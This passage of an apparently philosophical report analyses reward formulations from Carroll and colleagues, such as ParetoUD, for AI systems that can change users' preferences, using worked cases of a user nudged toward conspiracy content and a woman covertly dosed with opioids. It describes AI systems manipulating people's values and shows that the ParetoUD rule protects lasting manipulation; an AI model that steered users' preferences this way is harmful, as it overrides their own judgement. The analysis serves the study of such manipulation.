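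| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not change how their wants develop | It may leave the system able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | The person's at this step only | The system can still influence people, and it can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | Those of one reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Inaction may be the only policy all of them accept |

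For Mara, the privileged reward could represent either an estimate of her old values or what she would want if she were ideally reflective, but someone would have to specify it.

Restoration doesn't quite match any of the eight, because it depends on how Mara reaches her final view. Final reward would treat Mara the same whether she had thought carefully or the system had flattered her into agreement. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score the change from one reward function to another, but suggest that a richer model might allow this.

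Their work also shows that recovering someone's original values might not solve the problem. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that used his original scores would push him to become a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he was. An old diary could mislead Mara's helpers in the same way.

The numbers in such a model don't show which self deserves authority. Suppose the system encourages a shy man to join a choir instead of showing him conspiracy content. He scores the first rehearsal −100 and every later one 100, as Bob does with the videos. Many people would think the system had helped him. Carroll and colleagues make this point generally: our judgement can reverse when the story changes, even if the mathematics stays the same.

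### Bob when the change fades and when it lasts

ParetoUD looks like the most promising of the eight for a manipulated person, because it doesn't require anyone to choose the correct self. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if every self the person could become scores it at least as highly as inaction:

U(π, θ) ≥ U(inaction, θ) for every self θ

Here U is the expected total score when the same self judges every step. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

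Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and that doing nothing scores 0 for both selves. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy content scores −300 according to his natural self and 300 according to his influenced self. The rule forbids the content because his natural self prefers inaction. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, so he recovers. His influenced self would much prefer the content but can't block the recovery, because the rule always allows inaction.

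This report adds the next version to make Bob's case more like Mara's. Suppose the change is permanent unless the system takes a new action called "restore", which returns Bob to his natural state. His natural self scores restoration 100 and his influenced self scores it −100. The table shows the scores for a single action.

| Version | Action | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob | Allowed? | Bob afterwards |
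|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change fades | Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes | Natural |
| The change fades | Show content | −100 | 100 | No | Influenced |
| The change lasts | Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes | Influenced |
| The change lasts | Show content | −100 | 100 | No | Influenced |
| The change lasts | Restore | 100 | −100 | No | Natural |

The rule lets Bob recover if the change fades and forbids the system to restore him if it lasts. His two selves disagree just as much in both versions, and only the result of doing nothing has changed. A manipulator who makes a lasting change therefore gets more protection from the rule than one whose influence wears off. (If influenced Bob didn't mind being restored, the rule would allow it, but successful manipulators often make people mind.)

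The result is even worse without the "restore" action, because Carroll and colleagues consider only selves the person can reach. If Bob is already influenced and nothing can change him back, his natural self no longer counts. Only his influenced self remains, and it scores conspiracy content 100, so the rule now favours showing him that content. Anyone who applied the rule to Mara would also have to decide whether her earlier self counts, although nobody knows whether she could return to it.

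Kanwal and Tran concede that inaction is a poor baseline where addiction is involved, but using what would have happened without the manipulation would require knowing Mara's lost history. One could instead ignore the influenced self's objection, but that needs a justification. If the justification is that this self can't reflect properly, we must again ask what counts as proper reflection.

Mara's case differs from Bob's because inaction would leave her without a supply. Suppose her present self scores that outcome 0, a secure prescription 100 and each conversation about her partner −20. A plan with the prescription and four conversations scores 20, so her present self prefers it to inaction. If her other possible selves prefer it too, the rule allows it.

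This is encouraging because it means Mara might welcome help overall while disliking parts of it. But the rule would also let the system require all four conversations in return for the prescription. The total would be the same, and Mara would have very little freedom to refuse, which is another reason to give her the prescription without conditions.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between being cautious, which risks privileging inaction, and making difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory that settles such questions.

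### Why a capacity baseline is easier to check

The baseline problem does return, because someone has to decide when Mara's answer counts, but it is more manageable. Her value baseline was private and is gone, so nobody can check a guess about it. The capacity baseline concerns abilities that many people have now, so researchers can study those people, and anyone can examine and dispute the results.

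For example, researchers could interview 500 adults who face a decision about long-term medication and who, as far as anyone knows, have not been manipulated. Suppose 475 of them can explain their main options in their own words, but only 200 can describe a reasonable life under each option. A threshold that required both would fail at least 300 ordinary patients. If no one would take the decision away from those patients, it would be unfair to require more of Mara. The threshold suggested for her requires her to describe both lives, so such a study might show that it is too strict.

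Other people's abilities can help set Mara's capacity baseline, because it is reasonable to require roughly the same understanding from everyone who makes the same kind of decision. Researchers can also survey what other people value, but an average would be a poor substitute for her own values, because she is entitled to want something different from most people.

Researchers would still have to choose whom to study. People who have taken methadone for decades may describe a life on opioids much better than people who have never used them. Choosing the group is another value judgement, but others can see it and object.

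Freyenhagen and O'Shea recommend something similar for capacity tests in general. They want a test's values to be transparent and its conditions open to democratic challenge, and they urge caution about restricting liberty, given the history of such restrictions. For Mara's system, developers could publish the threshold and the reasons for it, and give people who use opioids a say in setting it. Someone the system had classified as not ready could then challenge both the threshold and how the system applied it.

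Public debate doesn't guarantee a good standard. American psychiatrists openly classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and many people suffered for it before protest and argument helped change the classification. A standard for people who use drugs could likewise contain prejudices that almost everyone shares. Mistakes should therefore harm Mara as little as possible. If the threshold is too high, she should still have her prescription and freedom while others argue about it.

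People also need to agree on less to set a threshold than to define an ideal. A priest, a doctor and a woman who has taken methadone for twenty years might never agree on what perfect reflection about drugs is. They could still agree that Mara isn't ready while she is vomiting and can't think beyond the next hour. They could probably also agree that she is ready once she knows her history, understands her options and has repeated her answer to someone who gains nothing from it.

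People will still disagree about cases near the line. The cliff edge that Auckland describes makes these disagreements matter a great deal, because someone just below the line may lose the right to decide. Mara should lose much less by falling below it, because she keeps her prescription and her everyday choices either way.

### When sound reflection endorses the overwritten values

Suppose everyone accepts the threshold, and Mara meets it. She condemns what her partner did, but after months of thought she says that she likes the calm opioids give her and wants to keep taking them. Her partner's manipulation may then seem to have succeeded.

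People often examine a desire by comparing it with other things they care about. If the dosing changed only Mara's desire for opioids, she can still compare that desire with her other values. She may notice that she loses her mornings to the drug and decide that they matter more. But if years of dosing and isolation also taught her to value quiet, numbness and being looked after, those values all give her reasons to keep taking the drug. She could reason without making a mistake and still endorse the life her manipulator left her with.

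One reason to call this a failure is that her answer depends on an arbitrary fact about her partner. If he had put a stimulant in her food, she might now be defending stimulants just as thoughtfully. The interviews with anorexia patients also show how completely an illness can seem to become part of who someone is. A method meant to undo manipulation should arguably be able to separate such changes from the person, and this method hasn't done so in her case.

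But everyone's values depend on facts they didn't choose. A devout adult might have been equally devout in another religion if she had grown up in another country, yet we don't usually ignore her considered faith for that reason. Covert dosing is much worse than an ordinary upbringing, because it gave Mara no chance to resist. Restoration can't change that history, but it gives her that chance now. If her helpers still reject her answer, they are asking her to justify her values without relying on any values she has, which nobody can do.

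We can separate the wrong Mara's partner did from her authority over her life now. Suppose a man loses the use of his legs in an assault, and years later says he wouldn't give up the life he has built since. His attacker is still guilty, and he has still suffered a terrible injury, but a doctor has no right to reorganise his life around what he wanted before. Similarly, Mara's endorsement doesn't excuse her partner, but it is evidence about what she wants now, and the system should act on it.

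Her endorsement counts as a success for restoration because the aim was to enable her to judge for herself. It doesn't show that she is the person she would have been, or that her earlier self would have approved. Like later gratitude for treatment, it may partly result from what others did to her. The system should renew her prescription without claiming she has recovered her true values.

If nearly everyone who went through restoration ended up endorsing whatever a manipulator had given them, though, we would have good reason to doubt that the process helped people question much. Researchers could test this using a minor choice, with volunteers who agree beforehand that someone may try to influence them. They would persuade half the volunteers in one direction and half in the other, so that the groups differed by 20 points on a 100-point scale. They would then explain what they had done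 and give both groups the same help to reflect.

If the gap fell to 2 points, reflection would have removed most of the researchers' influence. A gap of 18 would suggest that most of it remained. The gap could also close because both groups had adopted their helper's opinion, so the researchers should use several helpers who disagree and check whether the volunteers' final answers depend on which helper they had.
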